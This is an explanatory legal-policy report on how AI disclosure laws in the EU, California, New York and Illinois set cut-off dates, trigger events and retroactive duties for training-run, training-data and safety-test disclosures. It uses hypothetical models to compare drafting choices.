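# Cut-off dates and retroactivity in laws requiring AI developers to disclose training runs and safety tests

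## What a cut-off date does in a disclosure law

AI disclosure laws require companies that build large AI models to tell a regulator, their customers or the public how they made the models and what they found in safety tests. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act of 2024. California has one statute on training data, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), and another on the most powerful models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Many of the models were already in use when legislators wrote these laws, so each law needed rules on when the duties begin and what a developer must do about a model it trained before they existed.

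The cut-off date determines which models a disclosure law covers. If the date is too early, the law covers models whose training records may be gone, and developers will complain that the legislature changed the rules after the fact. A date that is too late leaves out the models people actually use.

### Training runs and how laws measure them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. Developers usually begin with one long pre-training run on a great mass of text or images, which gives the model its general abilities, and then adjust the result in shorter runs known as fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding reading of the Act by the body that enforces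 it, treat all of this as the life of a single model, which begins when the large pre-training run starts. ("General-purpose" here means able to do a wide range of tasks, as the models behind chatbots are.)

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Commission describes two ways to estimate the total. A developer can work from the hardware:

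C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which they ran, H their peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed they achieved on average. For many large language models it can also work from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens thus comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. One of the Commission's hardware examples used 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and half of it achieved, that makes 6.5 × 10^23.

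Legislators use these totals to decide which models a law covers. The Commission will normally regard a model above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must also assess risks and report serious incidents. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. This count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). On the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, 10,000 of them would need about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10^26, so a statutory date can easily fall in the middle of such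 a run.

### What developers must disclose

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the data used to train it, even if the provider releases the model under an open-source licence. Providers must use the European Commission's template, which requires them to list the main datasets, the names of the programs that collected web pages, the period of collection and, for larger firms, the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data exercise their rights.

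A report of a training run and its compute is a separate document with a different reader, which in the EU is the Commission. A provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the compute to two significant digits and how it was estimated. The duty can arise before training ends, because developers allocate their chips in advance and can foresee that a run will cross the threshold. California's SB 53 has no equivalent duty. Its text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses 10^26 FLOP to decide who must comply but does not require developers to publish a compute figure.

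SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose safety-test results. When it releases a new frontier model, a "large frontier developer", meaning one above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of such models, by default every three months. In Europe, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, and those that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice submit a safety report to the regulator before release, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

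A drafter has reason to treat disclosures about compute, training data and safety tests separately, because the same cut-off date can be easy to meet for one and impossible for another. A developer can often estimate the compute of an old run from two numbers it is unlikely to have lost, and the European Commission accepts an error of 30%. The estimate is harder if the developer generated private synthetic data, because the European count includes the compute spent on it, even for samples that were thrown away. A list of scraped domains is much harder to reconstruct if nobody kept the logs. A developer can run new safety tests on an old model as long as it still has the parameters, but those tests won't show what the developer knew on the day of release.

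### Six dates in one statute

A disclosure statute can have six separate dates, though people speak of the day a law "took effect" as if there were only one. The European rules for general-purpose models include most of the six.

A law must first be passed. The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024. Passage can take several days. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the California Senate held its final vote on SB 53 on 13 September 2025, and the bill became a chapter of state law on 29 September, when the governor signed it. A text becomes part of the law when it enters into force, which for the AI Act was 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes. Model developers were not required to provide any documents on that day.

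The duties began on the application date, 2 August 2025. From then on, a company that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market had to have documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Enforcement started a year later because the Act delays its article on fines, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and impose penalties since 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests within the month, some of them to more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

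Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the three August dates together, which helps because they are easy to confuse. Two developers with near-identical models can face different deadlines. If one first offered its model in the EU on 1 August 2025, it has until August 2027 to publish a summary. If the other did so on 3 August 2025, it owed the summary at release. If it still hasn't published one, it now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

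The European rules cover models that providers had already placed on the market, whatever their age. AB 2013 instead sets a look-back date, a date before the law's passage from which it covers models. According to the legislative digest that CalMatters carries, developers had to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026 for generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022.

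In July 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. The old text exempted systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 unless their design later changed significantly. The new text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* prints beside the old, exempts those on the market before the rules begin to apply. The postponement therefore gave companies more time and also exempted the systems they release in the meantime, except those meant for public authorities, as long as the design does not change significantly. An exemption tied to "the date of application" instead of a calendar date will probably cover more systems with every delay.

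### Four ways to treat existing models

Most of a drafter's options are versions of four designs. In the table, a trigger event is the event the law uses to assign a date to a model, such as the start of training or the first release.

| Design | Models covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-only rule | Those whose trigger event falls on or after the application date | SB 53: safety summaries are due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model |
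| Catch-up deadline | New models at once, existing models by a later date | AI Act: models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Look-back date | Those released or trained since a date before the law was passed | AB 2013: systems released since 1 January 2022 |
| Status-based duty | Any qualifying model that a developer now holds, offers or has trained, whatever its age | SB 53: anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model must report critical safety incidents |

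Supporters of a forward-only rule first point to its predictability. A developer knows what the law requires before it spends money on a run, and it can keep the right records as it goes, which costs far less than reconstructing them afterwards. SB 53 reflects this concern by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the statute's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell that the law will cover them before they begin to train or deploy a model. A forward-only rule also gives nobody grounds to complain about new duties being attached to past runs.

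The case for a catch-up deadline is that a company that built a product on a model from early 2025 needs the documentation as much as one that chose a newer model, and a permanent exemption would reward whoever released first. Still, the owners of older models can fairly ask for time to comply. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, calls the European transition "sensible" because working out what the rules require and then following them takes considerable effort. The firm advises the industry, but its argument is hard to dispute in the case of a company with several old models and few records of them.

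The best argument for a look-back date is that if training-data summaries exist so that people can exercise rights over their work, they have to cover the training in which that work was copied. A photographer who suspects that a developer copied her pictures in 2023 learns nothing from a law that covers only 2026 training runs. With a fixed date in the past, developers also know how far back they have to search. A second argument concerns evidence for later regulation. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to build that evidence, and a supporter of looking back would add that it is worth more with a baseline from before the law.

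A status-based duty appeals to those who care most about present danger. If thieves copy a powerful model's parameters and people die as a result, it hardly matters whether the model was trained in 2024 or 2026. SB 53 accordingly requires a report within 15 days of discovery, regardless of the model's age. This design works well for incidents, security and current risk assessments, which all concern things the developer can observe now. For training data it is much harsher than it looks, because everyone who offers a model would have to describe what went into it, however long ago the model was trained.

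A legislature can choose a different design for each duty in a statute, as the two SB 53 entries in the table suggest. This seems better than using one design throughout, because records of old data, old compute and old tests survive differently.

### Reporting the past and punishing it

Three of the four designs can require a developer to disclose something it did before the law existed. Critics tend to call any such duty retroactive, but the word has two different meanings. A hypothetical case shows the difference.

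Suppose a developer finished a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when no law required it to tell anyone, and still offers the model. In 2026 a legislature passes a disclosure law. In one version, anyone who offers a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must report its training compute by 1 July 2027 or be fined. The developer can calculate the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, file the figure and avoid the fine. In another version, anyone who completed such a run after 1 January 2023 and did not report it within two weeks owes a fine. The developer would then owe the fine as soon as the law took effect, with no way to avoid it, even though not reporting was lawful at the time.

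The first version requires a report today about 2023 and fines a developer for failing to provide it in 2027, while the second punishes conduct in 2023. Courts have their own tests for what counts as retroactive, but a drafter can learn a lot by checking whether the developer can still avoid the penalty after the law is passed.

The European rules contain a real example of the milder kind. The Commission expected providers that had trained but not yet released a systemic-risk model by 2 August 2025 to notify it of the model within two weeks of that date. The training run was in the past, but the duty to report it was new and providers could still meet it. Fines follow the same pattern. The Commission has said that it will fine providers that are not fully compliant on 2 August 2026, when its power to fine begins, so its stated target is non-compliance that still exists on that date. Even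 a fine for a summary missing in late 2025 would differ from the invented fine for 2023, because the duty to publish already applied in late 2025 and only the means of enforcing it did not yet exist.

The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a law requires records from 2023 that the developer had no duty to keep and has since deleted, a fine for failing to produce them in 2027 is close to a fine for deleting them. For older models, the Commission addresses this by letting providers state and justify the gap. A daily fine counted from the original training run has a similar defect, even if the law formally attaches it to a missed deadline in 2027. A drafter who wants only the report should therefore make missing a future filing date the sole breach, count any daily fine from that date, and say what a developer must file when the records no longer exist.

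## Choosing the event that brings a training run under the law

Developers work on a large model for months, so a law that applies from 1 January 2027 must also specify which event has to occur on or after that day for a model to be covered. The drafter can choose the start of training, the moment the run crosses the compute threshold, the end of training, or the model's release. Alternatively, the drafter can impose a status-based duty, which depends on the developer's present position and not on the model's history.

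The choice is hard because only the developer can see the early events. A model's release is public, but by then people are using the model. A regulator that wants to know sooner has to rely on what the developer reports about its own plans and computers.

### Four models and one application date

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, applies from 1 January 2027 and counts later training towards the total. Four hypothetical models show how much depends on the trigger event.

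- Model A took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer trained and released it in 2026.
- Model B is still in training on the application date. The run begins on 1 November 2026 and uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It crosses the threshold after 50 days, on 21 December, stands at 1.22 × 10^26 on 1 January and ends on 30 January with 1.8 × 10^26. The developer releases the model in March.
- Model C took 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Its developer adds 0.3 × 10^26 in February 2027 and then releases it.
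- Model D took 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and its developer uses it only inside the company.

The first four rows of the table assume a forward-only rule.

| Trigger event | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model C if later training does not count | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | No | No (1 November) | No, unless the February work counts as a new start | No | No |
| Crossing 10^26 FLOP | No | No (21 December) | Yes (February) | No, it never crosses | No |
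| Completion | No | Yes (30 January) | Yes (February) | No | No |
| Release | No | Yes (March) | Yes | No | No, there is no release |
| Present status | Yes | Yes | Yes, from February | No | Yes, if the law covers internal use |

A rule based on the start of training covers none of the four models, even though Model B is still in training when the law begins to apply. A rule based on crossing the threshold covers only Model C, the smallest. Rules based on completion and release give the same answers for these four, but only the release rule would cover a model that a company finishes in December and releases in February, and only the completion rule would cover one that it finishes in February and does not release.

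Present status is the only trigger that covers Models A and D, but it doesn't suit every duty. In 2027, Model A's developer can easily tell a regulator what it has and whom to call, but it can't give advance notice of a run that ended in 2026.

### Start of training

A rule that begins with the start of training has to rely on the developer's intentions, because the run has used almost no compute on its first day. The California Legislature's enacted *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) addresses this by defining a "frontier developer" to include anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass 10^26 FLOP. Model B's developer therefore qualifies on 1 November, seven weeks before the run crosses the threshold.

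The drafting is not quite consistent, because the same section defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Model B does not meet that definition until 21 December. A court would probably read the two definitions together, since the words about intention would otherwise have no effect. A drafter can avoid the question by defining the model as one that someone has trained, or intends to train, above the threshold.

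At this point, a frontier developer must respect whistleblower protections, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large one must also publish its safety framework (a document on how it assesses and manages such risks). None of these duties requires a developer to tell California that a particular run has begun or how big it will be.

For a time, the federal government required companies to report their ongoing and planned training of the most powerful models, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order's interim threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure that California, New York and Illinois later used. Companies also had to report who possessed these models' parameters, how the parameters were protected, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly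 reports from any company that was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The company would then have had to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

The order would have covered all four models in the example. "Ongoing" covers Model B, "planned" covers the February work on Model C, and the question about possession of parameters covers Models A and D. Under the Commerce proposal, Model B would have appeared in a quarterly report in the summer of 2026, months before its training began. Such early notice lets a government ask about security before there are parameters to steal, but it doesn't show what the model can do, because there is no model to test yet.

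In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation revived part of the idea by proposing that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A law on that subject would naturally require information before release. The proposal has no legal force, and anyone who turned it into a bill would have to specify whether "develop" includes a run that began before the law took effect, which they could do by adding the order's word "ongoing".

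The usual objection to early reporting is that plans change. Runs fail, companies run short of chips, and a regulator would collect notices about models that never exist. That seems tolerable if the notice is short. The number of models a start-based cut-off leaves out is a more serious problem. A developer that began an exact copy of Model B's run on 1 January 2027 would finish on 1 April and, on the same schedule, release the model in May. Until about then, almost every large model released to the public would fall outside the law, and people might reasonably question the law's purpose.

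### Crossing the compute threshold

The EU's two-week notification rule, which applies at 10^25 FLOP, is the main working example of a threshold trigger. Model B would pass that lower threshold after five days, on 6 November 2026, so its provider would have to notify the Commission by 20 November. The Commission would then know of the model about four months before its release, while Californians would have no report until March.

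The notice contains an estimate of the compute but little about the model's behaviour. It lets the Commission identify the developer and ask questions while the developer can still change its plans for testing or security.

However, the day on which a run crosses a threshold is a poor basis for a cut-off. Nobody outside the company can observe it, and even the company's figure is an estimate, for which the Commission accepts an error of 30%. If Model B's true rate were 30% below the reported one, it would cross on 11 January. If the rate were 30% above, it would cross on 9 December. The application date lies between the two, so a developer could honestly argue that the run crossed before it or after it. Starting the run 11 days later, on 12 November instead of 1 November, would also have moved the crossing to 1 January and brought the run under the law.

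A drafter can keep the early notice and avoid the dispute by requiring notice of any model that crosses the threshold on or after the application date, and of any that has already crossed it and is still in training. Model B's developer would then owe a notice whether the model crossed in December or in January. With the same two weeks to notify, it would have to report by 15 January 2027. The EU applied a similar rule in August 2025 to models that providers had trained but not yet released.

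### Completion

None of the four laws uses completion of the training run as its trigger, though doing so would have some advantages. When a run ends, the developer knows the final compute figure and can finalize the list of training data. A model that never leaves the company also has a completion date, so a rule based on completion would cover a model like Model D that its developer finished in 2027.

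It is hard to decide when a model is complete. Developers fine-tune a model after the main run, test it, and train it again if they find problems. Model B's main run ends on 30 January, but its developer will probably go on adjusting the model until March and may continue after release. If every adjustment counts as a new completion, the developer has to file a report each time. A law could count only the final adjustment, but the developer would then decide which adjustment was final.

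A legislature that wants this trigger would do better to name a narrower event, such as the end of the main pre-training run or the first time the company's staff use the model in their ordinary work. The second is also when the risks of internal use begin, and it seems more useful for safety disclosures, although the law would need to define "ordinary work".

### Release

The three American state laws all tie their public safety reports to a model's release. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315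 copy this trigger almost word for word.

"Deploy" in these laws means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A limited commercial launch counts, even to a single customer. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, and Illinois adds research to that exception. Model B's developer can therefore send it to outside testers in February without owing a report until March. This is sensible because the report is supposed to include the testers' findings.

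Outsiders can also check a release date. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, for the first time by 1 January 2027, it must consider whether developers can know early if the law will cover a model, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether people other than the developer can verify it. A release date does well on the last two criteria but gives developers little early certainty, because they can't know in November whether a release planned for late December will slip into January.

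Even if release is the event that triggers the law, outsiders can see that a company has released a model but not whether training it took more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish the figure, so someone who finds a new model without a transparency report cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. A one-line public statement of whether training used more than 10^26 FLOP would fix this and reveal very little else.

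All three states require the basic report from every frontier developer, but the main penalties for failing to publish one apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company with a model like B has the duty without facing those penalties. There may be few such companies at this scale of compute, but a drafter who copies the California text will also copy this gap in enforcement.

A law triggered by a model's release doesn't cover models that companies only use internally. The California legislature considered this problem late in its work on SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the amended bill no longer required public disclosure of risk assessments for these models. Instead, it required the summaries that developers now send to the state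 in confidence. The committee listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Model D's developer therefore sends California a summary that the public doesn't see.

The duty is also weaker than it first appears, because it covers a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The safety framework prevents this, because a large developer must describe in it how it assesses risks from internal use and must then comply with it. How much the state learns about Model D therefore depends largely on how demanding a framework its developer wrote.

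### Present status

New York has the clearest example of a duty based on present activity. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, however old the model is, without a current disclosure statement on file. If they have some presence in New York, the developers of Models A and D must file, and Model B's developer must file while the training run is still going on. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state has opened a registration portal, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use by that date.

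The statement gives only the company's name and addresses, its principal owners and three contacts. It contains nothing about compute, data or test results, so the trigger with the widest coverage currently produces the least information about any model. New York could require more, because the Act lets the new office that administers it prescribe the contents of the statement and consider further reporting requirements by regulation.

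That may be a reasonable tradeoff. A developer can assemble a list of contacts in an afternoon, however old its models are, so nobody needs a grace period. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is small for a company of this size, though other penalties may also apply. If the same trigger required a full account of training data, the burden on owners of old models would be much heavier.

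The duty to have a safety framework also depends on the developer's present status. Each framework applies to the developer's "frontier models", with no exception for those released before the law. Model A's developer does not have to publish a transparency report under New York law for the model's 2026 release, but on 1 January 2027 it must have a published framework that covers the model. It must also send summaries of any internal-use assessments. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's regulator has set quarterly deadlines for these summaries.

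The wording of a status-based duty can still leave some models uncovered. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a qualifying model. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of". If Model A's developer stopped training models in 2026 but kept selling access to Model A, it would still be a frontier developer in California and New York. In Illinois, it could argue that it is not one because it no longer trains models. A court might well reject that argument and read the verb as not tied to any particular time, but two extra words in the definition would have ruled the argument out.

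Illinois also left out California's phrase about compute the developer "intends to use", so it is less certain whether the Illinois definition covers a run that has started but not yet crossed 10^26 FLOP.

All three definitions require a developer to have trained the model, so a company that buys a finished model may not be a frontier developer. New York and Illinois require the developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes, but neither law expressly transfers the other duties to the buyer. Their penalty clauses for missing statements make this less clear by referring to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. A legislature that wants to regulate whoever controls a model now should place the duty on the person who holds or offers it.

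A developer's status can also change without any change to its models. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. It then immediately needs a framework for its older frontier models. Illinois gives such a company 90 days before the audit duty begins, and a similar allowance would make sense for the framework.

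### When the state duties begin

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text gives no starting date for developers' duties, so they began under California's general rule that new statutes take effect the following January.

New York's original RAISE Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the governor's first signature to 19 December 2025 and her signature on the amended version to 27 March 2026. The ninetieth day was 19 March, so the original version was formally in effect for eight days before its replacement. The amendment instead set a calendar date, 1 January 2027, which is safer than counting from a signature when everyone expects the text to change. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives the same date for the section that requires frameworks and release reports,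 so Model B's developer must publish a report in March.

Illinois law is less clear. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must file disclosure statements from that day, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, and annual independent audits begin on that day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The paragraph on release reports has no date of its own. Read literally, it takes effect with the rest of the Act, so Model B's developer would owe Illinois a report in March 2027.

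McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's note on the bill as the legislature passed it, instead puts the start of transparency reporting at 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) assigns the framework and the audits to 2028, and the disclosure statements and whistleblower rules to 2027. McDermott's reading has some merit, because a transparency report must summarise assessments that the developer made under its framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028.

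The literal reading still seems better for the basic report, which contains a release date, languages and intended uses and needs no framework. The later date is easier to defend for the risk summaries. The dispute may change little in practice, because a developer that has already published a report for California and New York can reuse it. It would matter to a developer that relied on the later date and then faced a penalty of up to $1 million. The legislature could have prevented the dispute by repeating the phrase "beginning January 1".

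| Law | Event | What the developer provides | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release | Public transparency report | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Present status as a large frontier developer | Framework, confidential summaries of internal-use assessments | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Release | Public transparency report | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
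| Illinois SB 315 | Release | Public transparency report | 1 January 2027 on a literal reading, 2028 on McDermott's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Present status as a large frontier developer | Framework and annual audit | 1 January 2028, with 90 days for the audit if the company qualifies later |
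| EU AI Act | Crossing 10^25 FLOP, or foreseeing it | Notification to the Commission | 2 August 2025 |

The scope of these laws may change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. A change in the definition of a frontier model would need cut-off dates chosen as carefully as those in the original law, since it would bring in existing models that the law did not previously cover.

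### Whether later training counts

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws all add a model's original and additional training together, and all three count reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Model C therefore stands at 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2027 and crosses the 10^26 threshold in February, about two thirds of the way through its additional training. If the laws counted only the original run, Model C would never qualify, whichever trigger event they used.

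The case for counting later training is that it can improve a model considerably, so a law that stopped counting after pre-training would measure a version that nobody uses. Such a law would also give developers a reason to move compute from the first run to later ones. The drawback of counting later training is that a model can become newly covered long after its first release. If Model C had gone on sale in 2026, its developer would need to keep a running total of compute and notice when an update took the model over the threshold. That is a modest burden for a company that pays for the chips, but the law should say that the duty begins when the model crosses the threshold and does not apply retroactively to the first release.

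The definitions are less clear when a second company does the later training. Suppose that another firm takes Model C at 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and adds the 0.3 × 10^26. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. In California and New York, though, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and this firm has supplied less than a third of that amount. One could argue that the original run counts towards the firm's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes that run, or that neither company is a frontier developer, in which case a model above the threshold reaches the public and nobody has to report it. A drafter can close this gap by placing the duty on the company whose training takes the combined total past 10^26, and by requiring the first developer to tell the second how much compute it used.

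## Models released before the law and records that no longer exist

When a disclosure law covers existing models, developers have to answer questions about work they did before anyone required them to keep records. Some can answer from files they still have. Others collected web pages years ago and deleted the logs to save space, and the engineers who knew what was in the logs have since left.

The EU and California both applied their laws to existing models. The EU set no limit on a model's age and gave developers a long time to comply, while California set an age limit and gave them less time.

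| | EU AI Act, Article 111(3) | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models covered | All general-purpose models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, however old | Generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 |
| Deadline | 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Time between passage and deadline | About three years | About 15 months |
| If records are missing | The provider states and justifies the gap | No provision |
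| Penalty in the statute | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None specified |

An age limit exempts the oldest models, whose records are most likely to be gone. Extra time helps only if the records still exist. Moving a deadline from 2026 to 2027, for example, does not help a developer produce a log it deleted in 2021. A law that covers old models therefore needs a rule on missing records as well as a deadline.

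### The European deadline

In the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 111(3) requires providers of existing general-purpose models to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. The amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left Article 111(3) unchanged, as the older version in *Article 111, EU AI Act* shows, so these providers gained no extra time.

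The phrase "take the necessary steps" in Article 111(3) is softer than it needs to be. For certain large EU databases, Article 111(1) uses "shall be brought into compliance", which describes a result. A provider with an incomplete summary in August 2027 could argue that Article 111(3) requires only an effort and that it has made one. The EU's own announcement, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), uses firmer wording, under which providers of these models must "ensure compliance" by the deadline. That seems the better reading, because a provider that falls short of compliance has hardly taken all the necessary steps. Still, a drafter who wants to require a result would do better to use the database wording.

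Unlike most existing high-risk systems, an existing general-purpose model must comply even if its provider never changes it. A provider that has not changed a 2023 language model will still have to provide a training-data summary in 2027.

The developer will also need a copyright policy. The Act requires providers to identify and respect the machine-readable notices that website owners use to refuse to let others mine their content. If a developer ignored those notices when it collected web pages in 2022, it can respect them from now on, but the model has already learned from the pages. Removing their influence reliably could mean retraining the model at close to the original cost.

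The Commission's guidelines do not require providers of models released before August 2025 to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

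This limit is sensible for a disclosure law, which is meant to inform people about a model, not to undo it. The limit does not protect the developer from a copyright claim, which depends on other laws. It is also only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the Act more strictly.

### California's look-back date

AB 2013 added section 3111 to California's Civil Code. A housekeeping bill amended the section in 2025, and AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* contains the amended text. The section requires developers to post documentation "on or before January 1, 2026, and before each time thereafter" that they make a covered system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. It applies only to systems and modifications "released on or after January 1, 2022".

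The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with twelve items of information. Six of these are essentially yes-or-no questions:

- whether the data include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
- whether they contain personal information;
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose;
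- whether the developer used synthetic data.

A developer can usually make some of the required disclosures for an old model from a few surviving documents or the memory of its staff. The others cover the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, the number and types of data points, the period of collection, and when the developer first used each dataset. The law accepts general ranges for the number of data points, and estimates for datasets that keep changing. It doesn't allow ranges or estimates for the dates of first use, which are probably the first thing a developer loses track of.

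The law also covers data collected before 2022, because the cut-off depends on when the developer released the system, and developers collect data well before release. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* dates the start of its data collection to about 2018, six years before the governor signed the law. Elon Musk's company xAI began developing models only in 2023, so none of its models is old enough to be exempt.

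Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) called 1 January 2022 the "retroactive cutoff" and advised companies to document their use of datasets from that day onwards, at every stage from collection to training. The advice came in June 2025, so companies that followed it had to reconstruct records for the preceding three and a half years. Even complete records from January 2022 onwards would miss much of the data behind a system released in spring 2022.

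A system released in 2021 and never changed is outside the law, because the 2022 date most naturally applies to both systems and modifications. If a developer substantially modified a 2021 system in 2023, the law covers the modification. But the documentation must describe the data used to train "the generative artificial intelligence system or service", which suggests that the developer has to describe the original data too. A drafter can avoid this by limiting the duty to data first used on or after the look-back date.

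### Systems withdrawn before 2026

Suppose a developer released a chatbot in March 2023 and shut it down in June 2025. It is unclear whether the developer had to post documentation by January 2026.

The argument that the law does not cover the withdrawn chatbot depends on the present tense. The section concerns a system that "is made publicly available to Californians for use", and nobody makes the old chatbot available in 2026. On this interpretation, the 2022 date still serves to exclude older systems that remain on sale. The legislature also presented the law as a way to inform consumers, and a withdrawn chatbot no longer has any consumers to inform. A summary in Tech Policy Press' *California Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly describes the law as covering "all current and future" systems.

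There is also a grammatical argument for the wider interpretation. The phrase "is made publicly available" goes with "each time thereafter". The deadline of 1 January 2026 comes before those words and has no condition of its own, so it could apply to everything released since 2022. The law's purpose may also support this interpretation. A photographer whose pictures a developer used for a chatbot in 2023 has the same interest in knowing about it after the chatbot shuts down, particularly if the developer used the same data for the chatbot's successor.

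Some readers of the law assume the wider interpretation. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI tells a court that to comply it would need to summarise the datasets behind all its models released since 2022. However, xAI is trying to have the law struck down, and a heavier burden helps its case. Hattingh (2026), who has no such interest, defends much of the law in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* but remarks that companies covered by the look-back "cannot now choose to opt out". That is fully true only if withdrawing a system does not end the duty.

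The narrower interpretation seems slightly better for a system that nobody could use after 2025, since a court may hesitate to require disclosures about a discontinued product when the law's wording is so uncertain. If the developer puts the chatbot back online in 2027, it will have to post documentation first under either interpretation.

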